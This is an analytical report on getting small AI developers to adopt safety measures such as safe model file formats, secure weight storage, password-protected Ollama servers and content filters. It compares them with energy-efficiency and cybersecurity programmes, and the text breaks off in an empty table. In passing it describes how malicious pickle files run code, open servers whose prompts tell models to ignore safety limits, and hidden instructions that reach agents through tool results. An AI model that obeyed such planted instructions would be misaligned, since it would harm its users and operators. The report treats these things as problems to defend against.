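If price were the main obstacle, people would accept a valuable free service once they knew about it. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) tested this in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* They studied a US government programme that insulates low-income families' homes and replaces old furnaces and windows. Each home receives about $5,000 of free work, and they estimated that the energy savings were worth between $1,500 and $3,600 to a household.

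Researchers selected more than 30,000 homes in Michigan whose owners were probably eligible, and chose about a quarter of them at random for an intensive campaign. Staff, many of them from the same neighbourhoods, made almost 7,000 house visits. The campaign also used 23,500 automated calls and more than 15,000 postcards and door hangers. Staff then helped people with the paperwork, which took another 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 visits.

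| | Left alone | Visited, called and helped |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2% | 15% |
| Received the free work | Less than 1% | Almost 6% |

The campaign multiplied participation by at least six, but about 94% of the households it targeted still didn't get the work done. It cost about $450,000, or more than $1,000 for each home that received the work, and somewhat more for each home that would not have taken part otherwise. The work itself cost another $5,000 per home.

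The remaining obstacles were mostly time and inconvenience. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of income and the deeds to the house, then meet contractors and put up with builders in their home. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that these burdens may have outweighed the expected benefit for most households. The campaign removed some of the paperwork but none of the disruption from building work, which resembles the product loss in the adoption condition.

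Doubt about the benefit could also explain some of the refusals. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015), a companion study of the same programme, found that engineers' models had predicted about 2.5 times the savings that households actually got. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017), a field experiment with 100,000 households, also found large non-monetary costs, with savings at 58% of predictions. Households that doubted the predicted savings were therefore partly right, and the same may be true of small AI developers who distrust safety benchmarks.

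Households that took part after encouragement from the campaign had higher incomes than those that came forward on their own, and auditors expected a smaller return from the work on their homes. Similarly, the developers with the most to gain from an AI safety measure might sign up first, and each further round of outreach might bring in developers who need it less.

### Free security help for small organisations

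The nearest precedent for free AI safety help is in cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, defences against malware, and prompt software updates. Applicants fill in a self-assessment, which a certification company checks. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical test. Both certificates last one year.

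Few organisations had joined the scheme ten years after it began. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in October 2024 that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate that February, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. A government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are probably more likely to get certified, which would explain some of the difference.

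Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023) provides figures for most parts of the adoption condition. The consultants surveyed 528 organisations with a certificate and 47 that had let theirs lapse, and telephoned 74 that had never had one.

Businesses with fewer than ten staff spent an average of £1,894 to get certified, and those with 10 to 49 staff spent £4,741. Waiving the assessment fee would have removed only a small share of this cost. Most of the rest went on staff time, outside IT help and new equipment. Each annual renewal took the smaller businesses four working days and the larger ones six.

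**Benefit.** Users' most common main reason for getting certified was that a public-sector contract required it (34%). The smallest businesses cared less than others about improving their own security and more about meeting customer and contract requirements. Of the 74 organisations without a certificate, 58% said they would consider getting one if a contract they wanted required it.

Of the organisations that let their certificate lapse, 28% blamed the difficulty of keeping up with changing requirements, 23% the expense and 19% the time. These figures are rough because the group included only 47 organisations. Nearly half had dropped out after the first year, which suggests that a subsidy for the first certificate would lose much of its effect at renewal.

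Of the organisations without a certificate, 64% had never heard of the scheme, so price and effort could not have deterred them. Yet about 80% called cybersecurity very important.

The UK's technology department, DSIT (2026), reports that the share of larger companies with Cyber Essentials has since risen from 23% to 30%. These companies have more staff to do the work and are more likely to have customers who ask for the certificate.

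One branch of the scheme offered free help to small AI developers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, launched the Funded Cyber Essentials Programme for charities and legal aid firms, and in February 2024 extended it to small companies developing fundamental AI technologies. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme*, companies with 1 to 49 employees could get about 20 hours of remote support from an adviser, followed by the technical test for Cyber Essentials Plus. techUK's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Plus Scheme* notes that the criteria later widened to include companies that apply AI in health, public safety and defence. The programme closed to AI and other emerging technologies in late March 2025.

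Neither the NCSC nor IASME, the company that runs the scheme, appears to have published how many AI developers took part. IASME's *Helping vulnerable orgs 'slam the door shut' on most common cyber attacks* (2024) gives a figure only for the first round, in which IASME approved 369 applications, all from charities and legal aid firms. The gap is serious because the programme directly tested whether small AI developers accept free security help. A few hundred participants would suggest that cost had been holding developers back, while a few dozen would suggest another barrier. The number of eligible companies that heard about the offer matters just as much.

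The programme paid for the assessment and for an adviser who did some of the work. Companies still had to buy any new software or equipment, find time to work with the adviser, follow stricter rules on staff accounts and devices, and renew the certificate after a year. The certificate covers a company's computers and accounts, so it helps to protect stored model weights but doesn't cover a model's outputs.

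#### Making free advice easier to follow

The NCSC has also tested what happens when free advice takes less effort. Its *Motivating small organisations to take action* describes a trial in which 67 businesses of fewer than ten people had two weeks to complete up to about 17 security steps. Businesses that received the NCSC's ordinary guide completed 1.4 steps on average, and those that received an article breaking the advice into small actions completed 1.5. A third group used an online toolkit that presented the same actions, recorded progress and gave rewards, and completed 4.0.

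Clearer instructions alone made almost no difference. The toolkit nearly tripled the number of steps people completed, but its users still left about three-quarters of the steps undone. The NCSC paid these participants, who reported their own progress. In a later five-month trial without payment, the toolkit drew about 2,500 visitors. Those who completed at least one step finished an average of 7.9 out of about 30, again roughly a quarter, and many of them were already interested in security.

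Lack of skill was less of a problem than the NCSC might have feared. An adviser checked 133 steps that six small businesses had marked as done and found that the businesses had carried out 93% of them correctly without help. A small AI developer who starts a well-designed task may also be able to finish it alone, so it is especially important to get developers to start.

#### A free scan that few water utilities used

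The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a service that comes close to being both free and automatic. After an organisation enrols, CISA scans its internet-facing systems for known weaknesses and sends a weekly report. According to WaterISAC, a security information-sharing group for water utilities, 165 water and wastewater utilities had enrolled by July 2023, roughly one in a thousand of the country's approximately 168,000 systems. Many that joined saw a large fall in weaknesses during the first months.

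The figure is old, and enrolment has grown since. PubKGroup's *CISA Report Touts Cyber Hygiene Enrollment Surge for Critical Infrastructure Orgs* refers to a sharp rise across essential industries. CISA was still trying to attract utilities in early 2026, when it issued a fact sheet of user testimonials (WaterISAC, *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Enrolling takes little effort, so the hours needed to sign up can't explain why so few utilities had done so by 2023. Many had probably never heard of the service, and some may have little equipment connected to the internet. Others may have worried about the work and expense of fixing whatever CISA's free scan found. An automatic safety evaluation could create the same problem for AI developers. Running the test takes no time, but a bad result might mean weeks of retraining or a delayed launch. The hours in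 the adoption condition should therefore include the time needed to act on the results.

Free help also depends on continued funding. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that CISA ended six other free assessments in September 2026 because of concerns about workload. Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry group, told Geller that "severe budget cuts" had forced the decision. The next month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that the agency planned a year-long review of its capabilities as it rebuilt after staffing cuts. Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, argues that something better must replace the assessments. Help that relies on expert staff is easier to cut than cheap software, and a developer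 who has seen one free service disappear may hesitate to depend on the next.

### Questions that reveal the barrier

Asking a developer "What is your biggest obstacle?" can mislead a funder. The invented start-up would truthfully answer that the filter takes 20 hours of work. A funder might then spend a year building a one-hour installer and find that the start-up still refuses, because the filter would drive away more business than it brings in. More specific questions would have revealed this problem earlier.

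| Question for the developer | Answer | Likely barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of this measure before today? | No | Awareness |
| If someone installed it today at no cost to you, would you leave it on? | Yes | Fee or hours |
| | No | Product loss is greater than the benefit |
| When you last tried to set it up, where did you stop? | At the payment page | Fee |
| | During installation | Hours |
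| Have you ever switched off something similar, and what had just happened? | Customers complained or the product slowed down | Product loss |
| Who has asked whether you have it, and what did they do when you said no? | Nobody has asked, or nothing happened | Benefit |
| If the test found a problem, what would you do next? | Delay the launch, or nothing | Hours of follow-up work |

The second question narrows the search most. A developer who would leave a free, installed filter switched on needs a subsidy, an easier tool or a default. A developer who would switch it off needs a less disruptive filter, or a reason from a customer, host or regulator to keep it on, so money spent on simplifying the installer would be wasted.

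The barrier will differ between kinds of developer. A start-up with safety-conscious customers probably just lacks time. A hobbyist may get almost no benefit from a safety measure, in which case even an hour of work is too much. Making the measure a default may still work for them, but only if it hardly affects the model's ordinary use.

Questions about past behaviour are more reliable than questions about intentions. The 58% of organisations that said they would consider Cyber Essentials if a contract required it were predicting what they might do. Their answer is more believable because 34% of actual users named a contract as their main reason for using it.

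A funder can test whether the fee and the setup time are holding developers back by removing both. It could install a filter free of charge for 20 developers who don't have one, show each of them how to turn it off, and check again after three months. If 18 have kept it on, the fee and the setup time were probably the problem. If only three have, the funder should ask the other 17 what the filter blocked.

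## Making model files and weight storage safe by default

Someone can tamper with a small developer's model file so that it harms whoever loads it, or steal weights that the developer meant to keep private. Software makers now prevent much of the tampering for free, mainly by changing the file format. Preventing theft depends more on what the developer's own staff do.

A team that publishes its weights doesn't need to keep them secret, so tampering matters more to it than theft. Its users need to know that the file is harmless and really came from the team. The team also has to protect its login, because anyone with the password can replace the published file. A lab that sells access to a private model has to worry about both tampering and theft, since it probably loads other people's files and stores weights a competitor might want.

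Theft of model weights from small developers is usually the lesser danger to the public. A thief who takes a fine-tuned version of a public model gains only what the developer added. The exception is a small lab that trains a model that is unusually capable in a dangerous field, such as biology.

### Why loading an old model file can run code

Most AI software is written in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, relied on pickle for saving weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. Some of those instructions call functions, and pickle puts almost no limit on which ones. This makes the format very flexible, but loading a file amounts to running a small program written by whoever made it. A malicious program could delete the user's files as soon as the model is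 loaded. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a text header that lists the name, number type and position of each block of weights. The raw numbers follow. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so the file has no place for executable code. The listed positions also let a program read one block without loading the rest, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains.

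The format holds only numbers, so the code that describes the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. Usually that is a library the user already has, but some models come with their own code files, which can be as dangerous as a pickle file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) treats these code files as a separate problem. PyTorch has begun to deal with part of this problem. According to the release notes *pypi torch 2.11.0*, one of its loading functions now prompts the user to confirm before it runs code from a repository outside its trusted list. Earlier versions only gave a warning.

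The other limit is that a safe file can hold a harmful model. Someone who has trained a model to give dangerous answers can still save it in the safetensors format, much as a phishing site can have a valid certificate.

### How safetensors spread

Hugging Face runs the largest model hub and also maintains Transformers, a library that many developers use to load and save models. It could therefore change the default format, and it did so in stages:

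1. In November 2022, people began to use a free online tool that converts existing PyTorch files.
2. An outside security audit followed. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that Transformers would now install safetensors automatically.
3. From version 4.30.0, Transformers loaded the safetensors file whenever a repository had one.
4. From version 4.35.0, in late 2023, Transformers also saved PyTorch models as safetensors unless the developer set an option to keep the old format, according to the release notes *pypi transformers 4.35.0*.
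5. Version 5.0.0 removed that option. As alm0stsurely (2026), in *The Breaking Change*, describes, LlamaFactory, a fine-tuning tool, still used the old setting and needed a fix.
6. In April 2026, Hugging Face moved the project to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body, and said it was working to build the format into PyTorch itself.

The conversion tool was a test of how widely a free and nearly effortless measure is adopted when it isn't the default. Anyone could enter the address of a public repository, and the tool would convert the model and send the owner a proposal to add the new file. The owner only had to accept it.

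In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) tracked proposals to convert models to safetensors in 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the proposals, and 83.5% were still open. The accepted share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the proposals made by Hugging Face staff, perhaps because staff were often converting models that they or their colleagues managed.

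Developers who left a proposal open didn't necessarily reject it. Strangers could request a model's conversion, so many proposals probably went to people who had abandoned the model or never saw the message. But a funder who plans to send small developers finished improvements should expect a similar lack of response.

Casey and colleagues also looked at 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors and updated in 2024. Only about 400 of them had switched to safetensors. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from accepting the tool's proposals. Almost a third of the changes happened on a single day in March 2024, which looks more like a few large owners converting their collections than many owners deciding separately.

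Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept their old files. The tool only added a file, so the old one stayed unless the owner deleted it. People who load the model with a recent version of Transformers get the safe file, but other programs may still open the old one.

Few owners gave reasons, and Casey and colleagues found only 27 proposals on which people had left two or more comments. The main concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported files that crashed or failed to load, and others reported worse performance. In one case the converted file produced the output of the original model instead of the refined one. Accepting a proposal without testing it was therefore risky, and the tool did not save owners the time needed to test.

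One developer said the attraction was speed more than security, because "Safetensors are loaded much faster into WebUI", an interface for running models. The product loss in the adoption condition was therefore negative, since switching made the product better. Even developers who didn't care about security had a reason to switch, which is rarely true of content filters.

In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer reported that an attacker could take over the conversion service. Repository owners had learned to expect its proposals, so they might have accepted a malicious one. A funder who pays for automatic changes to thousands of repositories should also pay to secure the tool that makes them.

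### Old models and new ones

In March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 4,553 provided models only in pickle format. Together they had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

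Pickle files are much less common in new models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3%. The overall share hasn't necessarily fallen from 44.9% to that level, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age. Most new models probably now use a safe format, while older ones keep their original files and are still used.

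The saving default probably caused much of this shift to safetensors. In the older repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, most of the safetensors files that did not come from the conversion tool appeared after November 2023, when Transformers changed its default. But there were only about 18 such cases. Large labs also adopted the format for their own releases, and faster loading would have persuaded some developers to switch anyway. Nobody has compared similar developers with and without the default, so the size of its effect is unknown.

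A new default for saving files doesn't change models that developers have already saved. Someone has to convert each of those files and test the result. Because downloads are concentrated in a few models, a funder could start with the 29 pickle-only models in the top 100 and pay an engineer to do the testing that owners worry about.

### PyTorch's safer loader

Users can also protect themselves when they load a pickle file. PyTorch has a restricted loader that lets the file call only functions on a short approved list, which is enough for plain weights. PyTorch introduced it as an option in late 2022, but few developers used it because it didn't work with all their models, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*.

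In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made the restricted loader the default (PyTorch, 2025). mikaylagawarecki's post announcing the change on PyTorch's forum, *BC-Breaking Change*, cited an incident at ByteDance in which an intern attacked large training runs through tampered model files. Such files are therefore a danger inside companies as well as on public hubs.

The new default broke some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one file that the restricted loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

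Some libraries responded by switching the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off the restricted loader in its own code because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Its users may never learn that the protection is off. Counting computers with PyTorch 2.6 or later would therefore overstate how many people the default protects.

A better-fitting list would give libraries less reason to do this. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's code to work out which functions its models need, and allows only those. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models, loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, and slowed loading by about 2.6%. But Qin and colleagues note that it blocked 36 of 51 models from YOLO, a popular family for image recognition. Developers who use those models would still want to turn PickleBall off.

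The restricted loader also needs maintenance. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a flaw that could let a malicious file run code despite the restrictions. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, but developers who never update from an earlier version keep the flaw. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still listed the older PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable.

### Malware scans and signatures

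Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and shows the result on the model's page. The scan is free and automatic, like a Let's Encrypt renewal, but it is difficult to get people to act on the result.

Qin and colleagues collected the scan labels of 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. A warning that appears on a third of files is easy to ignore. By contrast, Google designed Chrome's new prompt so that most people would rarely see it.

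Many warnings are also wrong. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 files that Qin and colleagues considered harmless, including all 21 that Hugging Face had marked unsafe. The 706 files aren't a typical sample, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for the other 685. Existing scanners can also miss malicious files.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless files and caught all 92 malicious ones, though on a test set they assembled themselves. If a scanner did as well on ordinary uploads, a host could block flagged files instead of just labelling them. Blocking with a false alarm rate of one in four would drive developers away.

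Labels alone haven't stopped people from using flagged models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 models flagged by a security database linked to Hugging Face. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) across more than 5,000 projects. They found no sign in the code's recurring patterns that developers checked where a model had come from, though some developers may have looked into the warning and decided it was a false alarm.

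Signing would let software make that check. A publisher signs a file with a cryptographic key, and the recipient's software confirms who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Free tools for this already exist. Sigstore, a project for signing software, automatically issues certificates that last only minutes, an approach that draws heavily on Let's Encrypt. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that signs AI models the same way.

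A signature protects users only if their software checks it. Library makers have little reason to add a check while few publishers sign their files, and without checks, publishers have little reason to start signing. The same deadlock kept DANE, the scheme for publishing website keys in the DNS, from being widely adopted. A hub with its own loading library could break the deadlock by signing every file at upload and checking the signature at download. This would catch any change made in between, but not a bad file that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password.

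### Storing private weights

A developer who keeps weights private needs several layers of protection. Large hosts supply some of them free and by default, others free but switched off, and a few only to paying customers. Terms change, but in 2025 the position was roughly this:

| Layer | What hosts supplied | What was left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Free on Hugging Face, but new repositories were public unless the user or organisation chose otherwise. Amazon's S3 storage was private by default | Choose the private setting |
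| Encryption at rest (scrambling stored files) | Free and automatic at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Encrypt laptops and backup drives |
| Access control | Basic controls free at all of them | Decide who needs the weights, and remove people who leave |
| Login protection (a second step after the password) | Free but optional for ordinary Hugging Face accounts. Microsoft had begun to require it for managing its cloud | Turn it on, preferably with a physical security key |
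| Logging | Amazon recorded changes to settings for free, but recorded individual downloads only if the customer switched this on, often for a fee. Hugging Face sold audit logs as part of paid plans | Switch on download logs and read them |
| Signing | Free tools, rarely on by default | Sign each version, and check the signature before use |

Encryption at rest is the most automatic of these layers. It protects model files if someone steals a disk from a data centre, but not if someone logs in with a staff member's password, because the host decrypts the files for any authorised account.

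A developer can go further and encrypt the model file with a key that the host doesn't have. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that a program can no longer read parts of an encrypted safetensors file directly and has to decrypt the whole model before using it. The developer therefore loses the speed that helped the format spread.

A second login step is the most valuable layer of protection for hosts to turn on by default. Without it, a thief with a working password can use all of the account's access, including to private repositories, and encryption at rest won't stop them. The second step takes a few minutes to set up and a few seconds at each login. It doesn't protect access tokens, which are passwords for programs that developers sometimes leave in public code by mistake. Developers therefore also have to limit what each token can do and delete old ones.

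A three-person lab could do most of the remaining work in an afternoon, including setting an alert for large downloads. Repeating the work when somebody leaves or the lab rents a new machine is harder, because no host can detect when a person has changed jobs.

### Which thieves these defaults can stop

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels based on which attackers each should be able to stop. RAND did not rate hosts' default settings, so the last column is an estimate.

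| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort | Are free defaults enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Yes, with the second login step on |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Often, if the developer also limits access and keeps software up to date |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | No |
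| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No |

Level 2 is a realistic goal for most small developers and is probably enough for a fine-tuned version of a public model. Level 3 is much harder to reach because it also requires protection against insiders. A staff member who needs the weights for work can copy them, and no default setting can distinguish legitimate copying from theft. RAND's advice for stronger protection includes keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting who can access them and hiring outsiders to test the defences, but a two-person company has nobody to do the monitoring.

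A small lab with a dangerous model therefore needs help from people. A funder could pay for a security engineer shared by several labs. A lab could also keep its weights only on a large host's systems, but it would then depend heavily on that host.

### Ollama servers beyond the reach of hosts

A host's protections don't apply once a model is on the developer's own machine. Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models locally. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,108 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

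Sources disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default. According to Ollama's documentation, the default address is 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. The user has to change one setting to open the ordinary version to other computers. The official container image, a packaged version that many people run on rented servers, already accepts outside connections, which may explain the disagreement.

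Many people have a good reason to change it, such as using the model from another computer or sharing it with colleagues. But Ollama has no second protection. Its local interface doesn't require a login, so anyone who can reach an open server can list, use and copy its models or add new ones, as KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains. Such a server doesn't even meet RAND's Level 1.

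Fewer than 175,108 servers were open at any one time, because SentinelLABS collected that total over 293 days and 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers in a single scan, and 54.8% of them showed signs that outsiders had accessed them. SentinelLABS and Rapid7 used different methods, so the lower count doesn't show that exposure fell. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys saw exposed AI systems of all kinds increase by 63% in nine months.

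Open servers also lack a host's other safety measures, such as watching for abuse and suspending accounts. At least 201 servers used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety limits, and nearly half of the servers offered models that could work with other software, for example by running code. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, and it notes that security teams often can't identify who is responsible for a server.

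Ollama's developers could add a second default that creates a password when a user opens the server to a network and refuses anyone who doesn't have it. Redis, a popular database, has done something similar since 2016. It rejects connections from other computers if its owner hasn't set a password or chosen who may connect. Setup would take users about a minute longer, and they would still get the access they wanted. A funder could pay for this change once and protect everyone who installs the update.

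### Why safe files spread more easily than secure storage

Measured against the five properties that helped certificates to spread, safetensors does much better than secure storage:

| Property | Safe model files | Secure storage of private weights |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can check it | Yes; software can confirm the file's format | Partly; software can see that a repository is private, but not whether the right people have access |
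| Each additional user costs almost nothing | Yes for new files; old ones need testing after conversion | Yes for encryption and login protection, but not for reading logs |
| It works with existing software | Mostly, after years of work on the libraries | Mostly |
| It doesn't slow the product | It makes loading faster | Extra logins and approvals slow staff a little, and encrypting the model file slows loading |
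| Users can see when it is missing | Yes on a hub's page, but seldom once an application has loaded the model | No |

A safe file format mostly protects other people, and it spread partly because it also gave developers faster loading. Secure storage protects the developer's own property, so a start-up whose income depends on a private model already has a reason to pay for it. A start-up that doesn't think it has anything worth stealing will leave the settings unchanged, so it depends most on the host's defaults.

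Customers have to ask how a company stores its weights, and a Cyber Essentials certificate covers part of that question. With the developer's permission, a host could also show customers that a model's repository is private and that every account with access uses a second login step. The host already has this information, so the developer wouldn't have to fill in a form or renew anything.

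## Supplying content filters that are free and already switched on

Microsoft and Google both include free content filters with the AI models they offer to developers. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the main filters are on by default, though developers can weaken them. The adjustable filters on Google's Gemini API are off until the developer turns them on. Either way, the developer spends almost no money or time on the filter. The main remaining drawback is its effect on the product, especially when it blocks harmless requests.

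### What happens when a filter fires

A filter can check the user's message and the model's reply. It scores each for every category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If any score reaches the threshold, the application receives an error instead of an answer. The filter can score a reply once it is complete or while the model is still generating it.

AI agents, which are models that can use other software, need checks in two more places. Microsoft is testing filters on the actions an agent proposes and on what the other software sends back, such as a web page that may contain hidden instructions. If a developer gives an agent its own filter settings, those settings completely replace the underlying model's, so the two extra checks don't run unless the developer includes them.

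The developer also has to write code that turns the error into a message the user can understand, because otherwise the application looks broken.

Some filters can label harmful content without blocking it. This lets a developer see how often a filter would fire before any customer is affected.

### Three ways to supply a filter

A developer can use a filter built into the host's service, send messages to a separate moderation API, or run an open-weight classifier.

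| | Built in by the host | Free moderation API | Open-weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Included with the model on Azure and Gemini | Free from OpenAI; some rivals charge by use | Free to download; the developer pays for computing |
| Set-up work | None on Azure; one setting per category on Gemini | A few lines of code for each check, plus code that acts on the result | Install it, run it, choose a threshold and test it |
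| Delay | Usually small; Azure can check a reply as the model writes it | One extra network call for each check | Depends on the classifier's size and the developer's hardware |
| Languages | Eight tested on Azure | Many, with uneven quality | From English only to dozens |
| Who updates it | The host | The API's owner | The developer, by installing a new version |

A moderation API suits a developer whose host has no filter, but it means sending users' messages to another company. Microsoft also sells its filter as a separate service, priced by use.

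Language coverage varies a lot. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and tells developers to do their own testing. Newer versions of Llama Guard add languages such as Hindi and Thai, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). François and colleagues note that the text versions of Google's ShieldGemma cover only English.

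The choice of filter matters for a developer with users in several countries. *PGuard* (2026) compared filters by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. WildGuard, a free filter, averaged 0.81 on six standard tests of users' messages but scored 0.59 on a test in 12 languages. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 0.81 on the six tests and scored 0.88 on the multilingual one. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwan, notes that a filter that officially supports a language may still be unreliable in its regional varieties.

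*PGuard* found that running a second large model to check the first can raise the cost of serving users to as much as 2.7 times the original. It is cheaper to attach a small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations. One version of PGuard, which is a classifier of this kind, added 3.6% to the cost on text. The similar classifier in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) slowed the model's writing by less than 0.5%, and its developers have extended it to 29 open models.

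Each model needs its own classifier of this kind, which few small developers could train. But downloads are concentrated in a few models, so a funder could pay for classifiers for the most popular ones and ask the publishers to include them. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal calculations, so the funder should also test the classifiers on fine-tuned versions.

Content filters can cause problems for developers whether or not providers update them. jaehyung1.lee (2026), a customer at LG Electronics, noticed that Azure had begun to rate previously blocked content as less severe, and asked Microsoft whether customers could see a history of changes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, by contrast, says that Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for models it has already released. This makes results more predictable, but developers have to move to a newer model to get a filter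 that reflects newer attacks.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST's tools

Most free classifiers come with a fixed list of harms. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from giving investment advice won't find investment advice on the list. To build its own filter, the bank would have to collect examples of forbidden content and train a classifier, then repeat both steps whenever its rules changed.

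OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free open-weight models that avoid this work. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model checks whether each message breaks it. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy. The smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed.

A small developer loses little by choosing the smaller version. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, it scored 82.9% and 79.9% on two public tests, against 82.9% and 79.3% for the version with 120 billion parameters. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing because it reasons in writing before it decides.

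That reasoning may not be worth the wait for ordinary categories of harm. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained a small classifier and a reasoning filter on the same data. The reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and the small classifier used about a hundredth of the computing. Na adds that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. In *Exstill* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard also beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on all four overall measures of accuracy. A developer with ordinary needs can therefore start with a small classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard makes more sense for unusual or frequently changing rules.

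OpenAI released the models with the non-profit ROOST, whose other main tools help people deal with harmful content after a filter or a user has flagged it. Coop, which ROOST acquired from the company Cove, gives staff a queue of content to review and helps them report child sexual abuse material to the US body that collects such reports. Osprey, donated by the chat company Discord, helps staff investigate and respond to incidents.

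Coop and Osprey save a safety team time, but a company still needs people to use them. A two-person start-up with a few flagged messages a week can manage with a spreadsheet, so the tools are more useful to growing platforms. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) reports that small and mid-sized teams are overloaded and that some of the most urgently needed free tools, especially for child safety, still don't exist.

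François names adoption as a priority for 2026 but doesn't say how many users there are. Neither OpenAI nor ROOST appears to have published how many applications run gpt-oss-safeguard, Coop or Osprey. Download counts don't show this, because one company may download a classifier thousands of times if its servers fetch a new copy at every restart, and a developer may download it once and never use it.

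### How a 1% error rate produces mostly wrong blocks

Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

The filter makes the right decision about 99% of the time, but only one in 12 of the requests it blocks is harmful. The 999 people whose harmless requests were blocked may complain or leave, while the 90 harmful requests it blocked would probably have caused the developer no visible trouble. Switching the filter off can look like fixing a fault, because the developer sees nearly all of the problems it causes and little of its benefit.

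A start-up with 1,000 requests a day would get about ten wrong blocks and one harmful request. A much larger share of blocks is correct where misuse is common. If 5% of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would block 4,500 harmful requests and 950 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be correct.

Real filters can do much better or much worse than 1%, depending on what users write about. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three small filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions, and the *SingProbe Technical Report* and *PGuard* used more general material.

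| Harmless material | Share of messages that each filter flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
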